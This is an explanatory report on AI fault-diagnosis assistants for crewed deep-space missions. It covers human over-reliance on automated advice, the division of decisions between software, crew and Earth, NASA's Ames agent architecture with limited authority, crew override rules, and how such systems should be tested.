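| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment | None | 20% of 44 |
| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment | One wrong diagnosis | 5% of 44 |

The rate varies so much between experiments that none of these figures can predict how often astronauts would make the same mistake. Training may explain some of the variation. In the second experiment, for example, participants had to pass a practical test of diagnosing faults by hand before taking part. The comparison within that experiment is more reliable, but it is based on only 11 errors and the size of the benefit is uncertain.

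One early wrong diagnosis also had a lasting effect on behaviour. In the two groups that worked for two hours, people who had seen it opened 97.4 per cent of the necessary readings, against 92 per cent for those who had not. Those who saw the wrong diagnosis trusted the assistant much less until it had made about 20 correct ones, but they kept checking just as thoroughly after their trust recovered. How much people say they trust an assistant is therefore a poor measure of how carefully they use it.

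Experience with one kind of failure doesn't prepare people well for another. Bahner and colleagues found that experience of missed faults made people watch the readings more closely during quiet periods, but did not make them check diagnoses more. About three-quarters of each group followed the wrong diagnosis at the end. In an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, wrong diagnoses in training made people check later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not make them watch more closely when the aid was silent.

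Training should therefore include both kinds of failure, and probably some false alarms with a real fault among them. Instructors would have to stage these in a simulator, because a crew might act on a deliberately wrong diagnosis of the real spacecraft. They would probably also need to repeat the exercise during a long mission, since nobody in these experiments had to remember the lesson for more than a few hours.

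Parasuraman and Manzey's review concluded that training cannot prevent people from following wrong advice. In the later experiment, two people still followed wrong advice after seeing the aid fail, which is consistent with the review. But the experiment also shows that the right training can make this mistake less common.

### Stating how confident the assistant is

The AutoCAMS participants knew that the aid was highly reliable but imperfect. Even so, 43 per cent of them relied on it too much, perhaps because this general warning gave them no reason to doubt one diagnosis more than another. A confidence figure for each diagnosis could give them a reason. If the assistant gives the pump a 55 per cent chance of being at fault and the power feed 40 per cent, the crew has an obvious reason to test the feed before replacing the pump.

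The 2026 Daphne-AT experiment offers some support for this. Explanations with numerical likelihoods helped most when the diagnosis was uncertain, but those explanations also included fuller reasons, so the numbers alone may not have produced the benefit.

Confidence figures are useful only if they match how often the assistant is right. For example, about nine in ten of the diagnoses it rates at 90 per cent should prove correct. Engineers can check this for common faults but can hardly do so for rare ones. The figure can also be badly wrong when the model doesn't include the real fault, as with the coolant leak that looked exactly like a bad flow sensor. High confidence would then discourage astronauts from making the check that could reveal the leak.

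### When an explanation helps

An explanation can help people catch errors by making a diagnosis easier to check. In AutoCAMS, people opened 97.6 per cent of the necessary readings when a diagnosis needed only two, but completed 91.1 per cent of the steps when they also had to operate the system. An assistant could show the relevant readings on one screen, next to the values they should have if its diagnosis is correct. A crew that sees an expected flow of 10 litres a minute beside an actual flow of 4 doesn't have to remember the normal rate.

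If the same explanation shows only the readings that fit the diagnosis, it gives the crew a plausible story and makes further checking feel unnecessary. The three students who remembered a normal nitrogen flow had received a diagnosis without an explanation, and the diagnosis alone may have influenced what they saw. A fluent paragraph from a language model could well have a stronger effect.

Average performance cannot separate these two possibilities. Suppose an assistant gets 90 of 100 diagnoses right. Without explanations, a crew accepts 72 of the 90 correct diagnoses and rejects 6 of the 10 wrong ones, so it judges 78 correctly. With explanations, it accepts 81 of the correct ones but rejects only 3 of the wrong ones, so it judges 84 correctly but accepts seven wrong diagnoses instead of four. The better average performance with explanations in the 2025 Daphne-AT experiment could hide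 a similar increase in wrong diagnoses accepted.

Researchers need to report results for right and wrong advice separately to tell whether an explanation helps people catch errors. The assistant itself should generate the explanations for wrong advice, because a researcher's version may be easier or harder to recognize as wrong. Another group could receive text of the same length that adds no evidence. If this group accepts the advice as often as people who see the real explanation, the explanation works mainly by sounding convincing. Researchers could also stop the simulation and ask participants what the readings showed, as Manzey and colleagues did.

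### Asking the crew for a diagnosis first

The assistant could raise the alarm but withhold its diagnosis until an astronaut has entered their own, so that its answer doesn't influence how they interpret the readings. In the AutoCAMS group without an aid, all but one member correctly diagnosed the fault that so many others got wrong, which suggests that this could work. This evidence is indirect, because nobody in that group went on to see the aid's answer, and people might still abandon a correct diagnosis when the assistant presents a different one with confidence.

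Its main benefit would be to reveal disagreements. Suppose the astronaut is right 91 per cent of the time and the assistant 95 per cent, roughly as in that experiment, and their errors are independent. They would disagree on about 13 per cent of faults, and the assistant would be wrong in about 35 per cent of those cases, compared with 5 per cent overall. A disagreement would therefore be ample reason to run another test. However, if one bad sensor misleads them both, they may agree on a wrong answer.

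Diagnosing a fault by hand takes time, so astronauts should not be required to do it while the cabin is losing air. It suits faults that can wait hours or days, or those where a wrong repair would be hard to undo. For urgent faults, a second astronaut could diagnose the problem independently while the first follows the assistant's procedure.

### Practising without the aid

Diagnosing first would also give the crew practice, which they will need if the assistant breaks down. In the last block of the first 2012 experiment, participants had to work by hand again, without the aid. They diagnosed faster than in the first block and no less accurately, so two hours with the aid had not measurably harmed their skill.

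The results were different for their ability to control the system. Between the first and last blocks, groups that had carried out the responses themselves got considerably better at keeping oxygen within range, while the group whose aid had done this for them got slightly worse. That group had kept oxygen closest to its target while it had the aid, so the version that helped most during normal operation left people least prepared to work without it. The effect was fairly weak, but Manzey and colleagues say it might be stronger in real work, where people use automation for months or years.

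An obvious response is to have the crew regularly handle some simulated faults by hand. The experiments didn't test practice schedules, so it is unclear how often crews should do this. Hands-on skills may need special attention because weightlessness could also affect them. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Human-Rated Spacecraft Systems for Long Duration Spaceflight Missions* (Anderson, 2026) reports that NASA is studying how spaceflight changes a crew's ability to take manual control during a simulated lunar landing.

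A crew's diagnostic skill is most valuable for faults that the assistant cannot recognise. Wu and Vera report that existing tools can solve only problems similar to earlier ones, and that people usually handle the rest with critical thinking and knowledge of the system. Crews should therefore practise diagnosing unfamiliar faults, not only those the assistant can recognise.

### What astronauts say they want

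Anderson also surveyed a specialised group of 123 people who might use such systems. Twenty-five responded, and most had experience as astronauts or analog astronauts (people who live in mock spacecraft or habitats on Earth). None wanted AI to make decisions fully autonomously. They consistently preferred an assistant under human supervision, although how much autonomy they would accept depended on the situation.

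The respondents trusted AI moderately. They wanted clear explanations and an override that is always available. The more serious the scenario, the closer to perfect they wanted the assistant to be. They would accept very little risk in life support and navigation but more in scientific experiments. All of them wanted to help develop and train the systems they would use.

About 80 per cent of the group did not answer the survey, and those who did may have had stronger views. Even if the 25 respondents had been a random sample, up to 12 of the 123 people could favour full autonomy and the sample could still plausibly include none of them. A result near 50 per cent would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. The survey is therefore decent evidence that full autonomy is unpopular with potential users, but weak evidence for finer distinctions.

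The survey is an even weaker guide to what these people would do in an emergency, because people who want to supervise an assistant may not supervise it well. The AutoCAMS participants also had the final say over each diagnosis, and most looked at the evidence, yet many still approved the wrong one. Those who misremembered the nitrogen flow would presumably have said in a survey, sincerely, that they had checked.

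Respondents also weren't dealing with an alarm, a colleague in danger or other urgent work when they answered. Fear and workload might make them accept advice they would normally question, or ignore an assistant they had said they would use. Anderson expects rigorous simulation to build users' trust in answers they cannot verify. But if the assistant is always right in those simulations, users could come to trust it too much. To find out how astronauts would behave, researchers would have to keep them busy in a simulator and have the assistant give wrong advice without warning.

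## Who should decide what happens after an alert?

Software should act by itself only when harm would come before a person could respond, and only with actions that engineers have approved in advance. The crew should decide everything else, with advice from Earth whenever there is time to get it. NASA's plans for deep space divide decisions in nearly this way, but they don't settle how much the software should do alone.

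| Who decides | When it suits | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Software, through automatic safing | Harm is seconds or minutes away and the crew can undo the action | Acting on a false alarm, or causing a second problem |
| The crew, with the assistant's advice | Harm is minutes or hours away and the crew can check the evidence | Approving a wrong diagnosis |
| The crew, after consulting Earth | Harm is hours or days away, or the fault is unfamiliar | Advice that comes too late or relies on old readings |

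A single failure can call for more than one decision-maker. In the 2013 cooling failure, software stopped the pump and flight controllers led the rest of the response, while the crew mostly kept to its normal schedule. The controllers tried workarounds for seven days before deciding to replace the pump module, according to *Safe Human Expeditions Beyond Low-Earth Orbit* (Vera, McTigue and colleagues, 2022).

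Engineers can settle much of this before launch, one hazard at a time. NASA's software engineering handbook calls for developers to analyze the time to effect of hazards and to document automation, safing and crew override. But an unforeseen hazard will have no such analysis, so the crew also needs a rule it can apply on the spot.

### When is there time to ask Earth?

Waiting for advice from Earth makes sense only if:

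*time to effect > crew's diagnosis + round-trip message + ground's analysis + response*

Diagnosis time is how long the crew needs to understand the problem well enough to ask a useful question. Response time is how long the crew takes to carry out the advice, plus how long the advice takes to work. When Mars is farthest from Earth, a radio signal takes about 44 minutes to make the round trip.

Suppose a spacecraft's signals take 22 minutes to reach Earth, and a cabin leak leaves the crew 15 minutes to respond. The first readings showing the leak would reach Earth seven minutes after the crew had run out of time, and even an immediate reply would arrive 29 minutes too late.

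When a module is leaking air, software could immediately close the valves that vent air overboard, because the crew can open them again. The assistant can also suggest which hatch to close, but an astronaut should first make sure that nobody would be trapped in the leaking module. The crew should still alert Earth so that controllers can start planning what comes next, such as how the crew will live in half the ship.

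Suppose that carbon dioxide is rising and will become harmful in eight hours (480 minutes). The crew needs 30 minutes to diagnose the problem, messages take 44 minutes to reach the ground and return, the ground needs 120 minutes for its analysis, and the repair takes 60 minutes. The total is 254 minutes, so the crew can wait for advice and still have 226 minutes to spare. That is enough time for a follow-up question if controllers want the crew to check something.

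The crew still needs a deadline. An hour-long repair has to start within seven hours of the alert, whether or not Earth has replied, and within six if the crew wants time for a second attempt. The crew may well need that second attempt. In *From Space to Street*, Vera (2025) describes response procedures as "one failure deep", which presumably means they cover a first failure but not another on top of it.

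The time to effect is often the least certain number in this calculation, so it is safer to use the shortest plausible estimate. If the carbon dioxide might become harmful in as little as four hours, the crew would be 14 minutes short and should start the repair without waiting. However, adding up the four times exaggerates the wait if the spacecraft sends telemetry continuously, because controllers can begin their analysis before the crew finishes its own. During a communications blackout that lasts days or weeks, the crew can't consult Earth about anything that must be decided sooner.

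Advice from controllers is also based on old readings by the time it arrives. In the carbon dioxide example, the readings the crew sent with its question would be 164 minutes old when the answer came. Controllers should therefore say which readings they used and what would make the advice invalid, such as carbon dioxide passing a certain level.

Controllers also cannot coach the crew through a fast-moving problem. Vera and colleagues cite research from 2012 in which crews with a communication delay of 300 seconds or more performed about as well as crews with no contact at all. They still want to use ground control for problems that develop slowly enough, because it will always have more people and expertise than the crew.

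### The case for more automation

NASA's work on Earth-independent operations, meaning missions that can manage without immediate help from the ground, favours a lot of automation. Vera's plan is for onboard systems to "automate as much as safely possible" and to work with the crew and the ground on whatever they can't safely automate. Astronauts would act as extra sensors and flexible problem solvers, and teams on Earth would handle whatever isn't urgent.

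The main argument for this is that four astronauts are too few to do the flight controllers' work and still sleep. According to Vera, flight controllers monitor the station's automatic systems and stop astronauts from making mistakes in procedures.

In some situations, a spacecraft must be able to act without a person. *Crewed Deep Space Systems Human Rating Certification Requirements and Standards* (Bayt, 2024) sets out NASA's rules for certifying that deep-space vehicles are safe enough to carry people. It requires a vehicle taking off from the Moon to be able to complete the manoeuvre without help from its crew or from Earth, because the forces could briefly incapacitate the astronauts.

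NASA's rules also require every crewed spacecraft to perform vital functions "autonomously". NASA's general standard for human-rating defines this as working independently of Earth (NASA, 2023), so a spacecraft whose crew operated every system by hand would still qualify. *HR-39*, NASA's guidance for software engineers on this requirement, goes further by calling for critical systems to put themselves into a safe condition even if the crew is absent or incapacitated.

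Requiring a person's approval may also add less safety than it seems to, since many AutoCAMS participants approved a wrong diagnosis. If approval is often a formality, requiring it mostly delays the response.

### The case for keeping the assistant advisory

The first argument against relying on software is that it may not be able to handle unfamiliar faults. Buckland and colleagues warn against assuming that AI will address anomalies. They include AI among the technologies NASA should develop, but to help the crew monitor data, analyse it and spot trends. Wu lists building systems that can solve unanticipated, novel problems as a long-term challenge. She also cites earlier findings that automation can increase people's workload when something goes wrong, especially if its designers didn't consider how people would work with it.

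The 2013 cooling failure shows how an approved response can go wrong. Restarting the pump was the standard procedure, but it made the loop colder. The valve was about 30 degrees away from its commanded position. No sensor measured the valve's position directly, so the station's computers calculated it from the flow. An automatic system that relied on this calculation could have kept restarting the pump.

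People can also act outside the plan. In June 2024, Boeing's Starliner capsule lost several thrusters as it approached the ISS. Wu recounts that astronaut Butch Wilmore took manual control but could not fully control the capsule after the fourth failure. Mission control recovered four of the five failed thrusters, and Starliner then docked automatically. At times the team worked near or beyond the limits of its flight rules. The case supports both sides, because software flew the final approach but could do so only after people had improvised. Near Mars, the crew would have had to do the improvising themselves.

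Tremper (2026) judges in *AI is not ready to fly solo in space* that AI is not yet intelligent enough to keep space travellers safe. Potential users seem wary too, and none of the respondents to Anderson's survey wanted full autonomy.

### Where the two sides differ

Both sides agree that an action shouldn't need crew approval when harm is seconds away, and that software shouldn't rush a repair that can wait until next week. They disagree most about faults that leave a few minutes to an hour to respond. Near Mars, that is too little time to consult Earth but enough for the crew to look at the evidence.

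For these faults, it matters a great deal whether the crew can undo the action. In the earlier example with hourly checks, an assistant raised about nine false alarms a year and fewer than two real ones. The false alarms would be a nuisance if each one closed a valve for ten minutes, but the first could end the mission if it dumped coolant into space.

A reversible action can still do harm. The crew can restart a pump that software has stopped, but equipment heats up in the meantime. Before approving an automatic action, engineers should work out how long it can stay in place without causing damage. The software could show the crew this deadline as soon as it acts.

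The other important difference is whether a small crew can check the advice. If the assistant identifies a faulty pump and an astronaut can confirm the fault by touching the motor, requiring the crew's approval adds a safeguard. If checking would take a specialist and an hour of analysis, approval mostly adds delay, and the crew would do better to ask Earth if there is time. If there isn't, the software can reasonably take a reversible action itself, but the commander should decide whether to risk an irreversible one.

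As a compromise, the assistant could ask the crew for approval, and if no one objects within a fixed time, software could take a pre-approved, reversible action. This would protect a sleeping crew. One of the older AutoCAMS aids worked similarly and may have encouraged people to check more.

### The NASA Ames architecture

In October 2026, Lopez-Francos and colleagues, a team led from NASA's Ames Research Center, published a design that lets the crew talk to an AI agent called the orchestrator. The orchestrator asks the crew questions, proposes what evidence to gather and passes requests to other programs. It can't decide how likely each cause is, approve its own requests or carry out critical actions. Separate programs with fixed rules do those jobs.

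One of them, the triage state manager, keeps the official record of the situation. The record contains the original alert, the possible causes ranked by likelihood, the evidence for and against them, and a log that programs can add to but not alter. For each piece of evidence, the record includes the source, time, location and quality, along with the original reading, photograph or spoken answer. A crew member who doubts a conclusion can trace it back to what somebody saw or a sensor measured.

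The official record of the spacecraft's state excludes the agent's conversation with the crew. If the agent told an astronaut that a valve was open, the record would still show what the valve's sensor had reported. This guards against a language model repeating its own earlier mistake as fact.

The design also separates actions that gather information, which Lopez-Francos and colleagues call epistemic, from those that change the spacecraft, which they call operational. Asking an astronaut about a smell or sending a robot to take a picture is epistemic, while switching a computer off and on again is operational. The agent can choose epistemic actions only from a fixed list, and another program checks each request first. Operational actions need the crew's authorization, except for pre-approved safing, and ordinary software with predictable behaviour carries them out.

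Suppose the evidence can't yet distinguish a leak from a bad sensor. The agent proposes a robot inspection, and the checking program confirms that the request is permitted and gets the crew's approval if necessary. When the results arrive, one program checks their quality and source before the state manager adds them to the record. A diagnostic program then ranks the possible causes again. The agent explains what changed and what remains uncertain, and the crew can accept, modify or decline the suggested response, or put off the decision.

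Some actions both gather information and change the state of the spacecraft. In 2013, for example, controllers moved the faulty valve through different positions to see how the cooling loop responded. It is safer to treat any such test as operational and require the crew's approval.

The separation also can't prevent every mistake. If the diagnostic program doesn't include the real cause, the crew may authorize the wrong repair based on a fully traceable record. The agent has no authority to make the decision, but it could still influence the crew through how it explains the evidence.

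### An ammonia alarm on the way to Mars

Lopez-Francos and colleagues illustrate the design with a version of the station's 2015 false ammonia alarm, set on a ship bound for Mars. The ship's software detects a possible leak into one module and immediately isolates the ventilation. This safing step is pre-approved, so nobody has to authorize it. The agent tells the astronauts to go to a safe area and confirm when everyone is clear.

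The system then asks the astronauts what they noticed before they left. It saves their exact words with its interpretation so that someone can later check whether the interpretation was correct. The diagnostic program considers whether the cause is a real leak, a faulty sensor or data computer, or another problem in the cooling system. The module stays isolated even if nobody noticed signs of a leak.

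The agent asks to send a flying robot that is already inside the module to gather more evidence. The robot's instructions specify where to go, what to measure, when to stop and how long it may take. It finds no ammonia and nothing unusual in its ordinary and thermal images. Separate checks show that a data computer is in an inconsistent state, so a false reading becomes the leading explanation.

The assistant retrieves an approved procedure for restarting that computer. Ordinary software carries out the restart only after the crew explicitly authorizes it. The alarm clears, which supports the explanation, but the assistant still can't declare the module safe. The crew needs an independent measurement of the air before it decides to go back.

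Controllers on Earth have no part in the urgent steps, but they could help with the last ones. Once the crew is safe in another module, the time to effect may be much longer. Unless the isolated module contains something the crew needs soon, the crew can wait for controllers to look at the evidence before restarting the computer or reopening the module. Automatic safing can therefore give the crew enough time to consult Earth, provided they can tolerate the safe condition for a few hours.

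The prototype has gone through the whole sequence in a test with simulated data, where it restarted a mock-up computer. It ran language, speech and vision models on a local computer, with a small desktop robot as the crew's interface. When the system generated the option of sending a person into the module, the checking program ruled it out.

This run showed that the system's parts, including the limits on authority, worked together, but not that the system improved diagnosis or crew performance. Lopez-Francos and colleagues have yet to test it with missing, delayed or conflicting evidence. A case in which a robot finds ammonia but the crew has noticed nothing, for example, would be a harder test of who decides what.

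### Who may silence an alert?

Bayt's rules require an alert about a fault in a critical system to reach the crew anywhere in the living area, soon enough given how quickly the fault will have an effect. Crew members could easily defeat this requirement by silencing alerts that annoy them, so the crew needs rules about who may do what after an alert.

Any astronaut should be able to mute an alert after acknowledging it, because a loud alarm makes it hard to think or talk. The warning should stay on the display, and the sound should return if the condition gets worse. Turning off the test that produced the alert is more serious, so it should require the commander's approval, a recorded reason and an end time.

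The assistant should not be able to silence the caution and warning system. If it could, one wrong diagnosis might remove both the alarm and the crew's reason to question the diagnosis. It could still group related alarms on the screen and suggest that they have one cause, as long as the original alarms remain visible. Controllers on Earth can recommend turning off a test, but near Mars the crew should make the change, since the controllers may not know what has happened in the past 22 minutes.

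### Overriding the software

NASA requires crews to be able to override high-level software, including automatic configuration changes and automatic aborts, except when switching to manual control would itself cause a catastrophe. NASA's general standard and Bayt's deep-space rules contain almost the same requirement, and both let each programme work out how to meet it.

An assistant that only gives advice is easy to override because the crew can ignore it. The ability to override matters more for safing. If software stops a healthy pump because of a bad sensor, the astronauts need a way to restart it and keep the software from stopping it again. Vera lists the ability to inhibit automation among the capabilities crews still need. An astronaut repairing a valve, for example, has to be sure that software won't move it.

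The crew also needs direct control, not just a list of options chosen by the assistant. Bayt says that when astronauts fly a spacecraft, choosing only among options from automatic guidance doesn't count as manual control. The same principle would suit repairs. If the assistant offers three ways to restart a cooling loop, the crew should still be able to command the pump and valves directly. Direct control has practical limits, since a person could not separately operate each valve that meters fuel into an engine, but could use a throttle that moves them together.

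Overriding should be quick but hard to do by accident. NASA requires spacecraft to survive at least one unintended action by an operator, even when something else has already failed. A guarded switch, or a second press to confirm, would help meet this requirement and add only a second or two.

Sometimes the crew will have to switch the assistant off completely, and the spacecraft's alarms, safing and manual controls should keep working when they do. Bayt also requires a way to limit the harm when critical software behaves dangerously, including when it produces wrong outputs, and points out that several computers running the same program can fail together. Restarting them may take longer than the time to effect. A backup that runs different software on separate power would be safer than a second copy of the assistant, and the crew would need printed procedures in case both fail.

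### Recording disagreements and reviewing them on Earth

When the crew rejects the assistant's advice, the record should include the crew's and the assistant's assessments and the evidence available at the time. An astronaut could say, "We think it's the sensor, because the second gauge is normal", and the software would save this with the current readings. A later entry should show what happened. Without the original reasons, reviewers could easily mistake a lucky guess for good judgement, or blame the crew for a sensible decision that turned out badly.

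The record should also include disagreements between astronauts, and between the crew and Earth. In an emergency, the commander should settle them and the crew should act without waiting for everyone to agree. NASA would have to take care not to treat every departure from the assistant's advice as a mistake, or astronauts might follow the advice mainly to avoid criticism.

In the Ames design, controllers can review the log when communication allows, but their analysis is advisory. They should start with decisions that the crew can still change. Vera lists four things that flight controllers consider, and each gives them something to look for in the log:

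- **Time to effect:** Has the deadline changed since the crew made its decision?
- **Next-worst outcome:** What would happen if something else failed now?
- **Common cause:** Could one fault explain several alerts that the crew treated separately?
- **Confirming cues:** Did the crew see the other signs that its diagnosis predicts?

A ground team is especially suited to finding what connects separate alerts, because four busy astronauts may deal with each one as it comes and miss the connection. Controllers can also review quiet periods, when a fault may go unnoticed because the crew has turned off a test or nobody has collected the evidence. After an urgent event, they can correct the engineering model and send the crew an update. The update should state what changed so that the crew can reject it if it doesn't match the spacecraft.

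NASA's rules also require that people outside the spacecraft be able to control it where this is necessary for the mission or would prevent a catastrophe or an abort, though they don't require constant communication. NASA's *HR-43*, the software guidance on this requirement, gives the example of ground controllers overriding an automatic abort caused by faulty sensor data. That could work near Earth, but near Mars the signal's round trip alone could delay the command by up to 44 minutes, and the crew might have changed the spacecraft's configuration by then.

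The same guidance calls for protection against incorrect or conflicting commands from outside. For example, software could let ground controllers operate equipment that nobody on board is using, but hold any command that affects a current fault until an astronaut accepts it. If the whole crew were incapacitated, the software could release that hold after several unanswered calls, so that controllers could still try to save the crew.

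## What should be tested before a crew depends on one?

Engineers should test the assistant first on recorded data and simulated faults, then on real equipment, and then in flight while nobody acts on its output. Crew trials with delayed help from Earth should come last, and they matter most because the crew and the assistant have to handle an emergency together.

| Test | Can reveal | Cannot reveal |
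|---|---|---|
| Replay of recorded data | False alarms on real readings, trouble with gaps and late data | Whether the advice would have worked |
| Injected faults | Misses and late warnings for chosen faults | Faults nobody thought to inject |
| Hardware simulation | Timing problems, unexpected effects of commands | Effects of weightlessness and years of wear |
| Silent operation beside existing alarms | False alarms in real use, crashes, gradual drift | Crew reactions, and most misses |
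| Crew trials with delayed ground support | Over-reliance, harmful repairs, conflicts with Earth's advice | Behaviour under real fear or after years of use |

### From recordings to real equipment

In a replay, the assistant receives old telemetry at its original speed, with the gaps and late readings left in. Engineers should train it on earlier data and test it on later data. If they split the record at random, a test reading may be almost identical to a training reading taken one second earlier, which makes the assistant look better than it is.

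NASA's report on the 2013 helmet leak is public, so a language model that has read it could name the blocked water separator from memory. Incidents that NASA has never published would be a fairer test.

A recording also can't respond to advice. If the assistant recommends closing a valve, the data continues as though the valve were open. Engineers can instead inject faults into a simulator that reacts to commands. *Robust Testing and Simulation Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence Systems in Spacecraft Operations* (Anderson and Simske, 2025) suggests thousands or even millions of runs with random sensor noise and combinations of failures. These runs are good for finding rare combinations that the assistant handles badly, but they all share the simulator's mistakes, such as making every leak sudden. A separate team should also choose the faults and keep them from the developers, which NASA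 did not do when it tested ACAWS on Orion data.

In a hardware simulation, engineers connect the assistant to real pumps, sensors and flight-type computers. Problems like the drifting clocks in NASA's desert habitat show up only in this kind of test. But equipment can behave differently in orbit. The space station's urine processor clogged partly because astronauts lose bone in weightlessness, which puts more calcium in their urine than engineers had allowed for. Tests on ground hardware would not have prepared an assistant for that fault.

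### Running silently

In silent operation, the assistant receives live data but does not influence what anyone does. Anderson and Simske propose starting on an uncrewed cargo ship, where people on the ground can compare the assistant's conclusions with their own, and then giving it low-risk jobs on the ISS.

Mission control would be another good place to test an assistant. Wang and Delgado describe MERAIDA, a language-model assistant for the engineers who support Orion's flight software. It runs on local computers, takes in fault data from Orion and searches flight rules and past problem reports. Four people on the project work on verification and validation, but Wang and Delgado give no test results. The team could record MERAIDA's answers over several flights before showing any to console staff, to learn how often the assistant is wrong in real use.

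Engineers can measure the false alarm rate fairly well in a few months of silent operation. If the assistant raises no false alarms in four months, they can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about nine a year. Misses take far longer to measure. The station averages 1.7 serious anomalies a year, so a year has an 18 per cent chance of passing without one, and 59 anomalies would take about 35 years to accumulate.

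Whenever the assistant gives a warning that the existing alarms did not, someone also has to judge whether it is a false alarm or an early sign of trouble. That person should study the telemetry before reading the assistant's explanation.

Anderson and Simske would let an AI system take part in decisions once astronauts trust it. Measured performance would be a better condition, because in the AutoCAMS experiments people's trust poorly predicted how carefully they checked the automation.

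### Scoring the crew and the assistant together

Suppose an assistant detects 95 per cent of faults, diagnoses 90 per cent of those correctly and then finds the right procedure 95 per cent of the time. The crew completes that procedure in time in 90 per cent of cases. If the errors are independent, the crew completes the right procedure in time for only 73 per cent of faults (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.90), even though each step succeeds at least 90 per cent of the time.

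The real figure could be higher, because an alert crew may catch a wrong diagnosis, or lower, if the assistant's errors come when the crew is busiest. Nobody can tell which from the accuracy of the parts alone, so a trial has to measure the whole system.

| Measure | How to score it |
|---|---|
| Faults found in time | Share of faults the crew deals with before the time to effect runs out, including those the assistant misses |
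| Harmful actions | Steps that damage equipment, endanger someone or use up a backup, including responses to false alarms |
| Recovery from wrong advice | Share of wrong diagnoses the crew rejects, and how long it takes to notice after accepting one |
| Workload | The crew's own ratings, plus performance on a second task |
| Performance without the assistant | The same crew's results after the assistant is switched off, compared with its results before using it |

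Tests should count harmful actions separately because troubleshooting can do more damage than the original problem. In September 2025, an electrical fault made the control system of a 70-metre antenna in California misreport how far the antenna had turned. NASA (2026) found that operators investigating why the antenna kept stopping had inadvertently bypassed its software and hardware safeguards, and it turned too far. They then tried to park it as a precaution, which drove it further and caused more damage. An assistant relying on the same reading could easily have recommended parking it too. At least one trial should therefore include a reading that makes a dangerous step look safe.

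Crews in a trial should handle some faults with the assistant and others with a one-page chart like the one in HERA. The trial should include unannounced wrong diagnoses, missed faults and false alarms. Real flight controllers should take part, with a communication delay of up to 22 minutes each way and at least one blackout. The delays in NASA's 2012 habitat tests went no higher than five minutes. At the full delay, advice from Earth may arrive after the crew has acted and contradict the assistant's recommendation, and researchers need to see how the crew responds.

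### NASA's request, and faults nobody predicted

NASA's Mars Campaign Office is looking for technology to help crews with faults that engineers did not fully predict. It published a request for information in December 2025 (Jamison, 2025, *NASA Issues RFI Seeking AI Technologies for Earth-Independent Space Operations*). The version amended in January gave organisations until 18 February to reply (NASA, 2026).

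NASA wants software that can spot anomalies, suggest causes, and estimate how soon an anomaly will have an effect and how uncertain that estimate is. It also wants software that can work with the crew to write a new procedure when no approved one exists, and check that the procedure is safe before anyone follows it. A new procedure could be dangerous even if the diagnosis is right, so it needs to be tested separately from the diagnosis.

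NASA is already evaluating technology on three kinds of equipment, with a mixture of simulated data, test equipment and data from the ISS:

- power distribution systems, which the request does not specifically tie to the station
- the Urine Processing Assembly, which recovers water from urine
- a four-bed scrubber that removes carbon dioxide from cabin air.

A power system, a urine processor and a carbon dioxide scrubber would test an assistant in different ways. A power fault can disable many other systems within seconds, while a urine processor may clog over weeks. The scrubber's beds take turns absorbing and releasing carbon dioxide, so its readings change constantly even when it is working properly. NASA says the technology should work on other systems too. One way to check would be to develop an assistant on two of the three systems and test it on the third. The assistant would be given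 the new system's engineering data but would not be adjusted to the test faults.

Engineers can imitate an unforeseen fault by deleting a known one from the assistant's models and training data and then injecting it. They could do this with the coolant leak from the earlier example and see whether the assistant misdiagnoses it as a flow sensor fault. The assistant could not be expected to name a leak, but it could still report an unknown fault in the cooling loop. NASA's request allows for answers at several levels, from a particular fault to an unknown fault in a component or subsystem. A test could give credit for a correct but broad answer and count a confident wrong one as a failure.

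Deleting knowledge from a language model is harder, because its developers may not know everything in its training data. Testing it on invented equipment with its own manual would help. Real surprises are even better tests, such as the vacuum cleaner that partly opened the oxygen regulator in Parmitano's suit, but engineers would have to disguise any that are well known.

NASA lists validation with people in Mars-like scenarios as a supporting objective, below the eight primary ones. That ranking is understandable for early technology, but it makes the most informative test easy to postpone.

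The request was for planning only and did not commit NASA to anything. As of early October 2026, no contract or test result from it appears to be public. *TX10 — Autonomous Systems* (2026), an unofficial digest of NASA's project database, lists the underlying project as running until September 2030. The project is supposed to progress from laboratory experiments to a prototype that works in realistic conditions by then. The digest also lists work on automatic safing and language models, neither of which is among the five projects in NASA's request.

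### How many trials are enough?

To be 95 per cent confident that the crew and assistant together handle more than 95 per cent of faults in time, engineers need to run at least 59 trials, even if every one succeeds. If the true success rate were exactly 95 per cent, the chance of *n* successes in a row would be 0.95ⁿ, which is 5.1 per cent for 58 trials and 4.8 per cent for 59. A lower success rate would make 59 successes in a row even less likely.

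| Success rate to exceed | Trials needed if every one succeeds |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

A good assistant could easily fail this test. With a true success rate of 99 per cent, it has only a 55 per cent chance of getting through 59 trials without a failure. To allow for one failure, engineers need 93 trials, and they have to choose that number in advance. Adding trials after a failure until the result looks acceptable would make the stated confidence too high.

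The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and that engineers draw the faults at random from those a crew might meet. Testing one stuck valve 59 times at slightly different temperatures does not meet these conditions. If the assistant recognises the fault once, it will probably recognise it every time, so the 59 successes provide little more evidence than one. A single success shows, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the success rate is above 5 per cent.

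Most real test sets fall somewhere in between. Suppose engineers run six versions of each of ten faults, or 60 trials in all. A common approximation for the equivalent number of independent trials is:

*effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)*

Here *n* is the total number of trials, *m* is the number of versions per fault, and *r* is the correlation between their results, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If *r* is 0.5, the 60 trials provide as much evidence as about 17 independent ones, and a perfect score indicates a success rate above roughly 84 per cent. If *r* is 1, they provide only as much as ten, and the figure drops to 74 per cent.

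Trials with people have the same problem, because a crew that handles ten faults brings the same habits to all of them. Fifty-nine fully independent trials would need 59 crews, or 236 people in crews of four, whereas Josan's HERA study had 16 people. Crew trials are therefore unlikely ever to prove a 95 per cent success rate. They are more useful for finding out how people make mistakes, while automated tests run the software through hundreds of different faults. Even thousands of trials give no assurance about a kind of fault that nobody included in the tests.

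### What NASA's standards leave unsettled

NASA's human-rating rules set demanding tests for equipment that can break. *Failure-Tolerant Avionics for Crewed Space Systems* (Hodson, Loveless and colleagues, 2024) explains the evidence NASA needs for a crewed spacecraft's computers, data networks and related electronics. Failure-tolerance requirements set how many failed components the system must survive, and reliability requirements set the minimum probability that it works for the whole mission. Because both apply, designers can't leave out a backup by claiming that a part is too reliable to fail.

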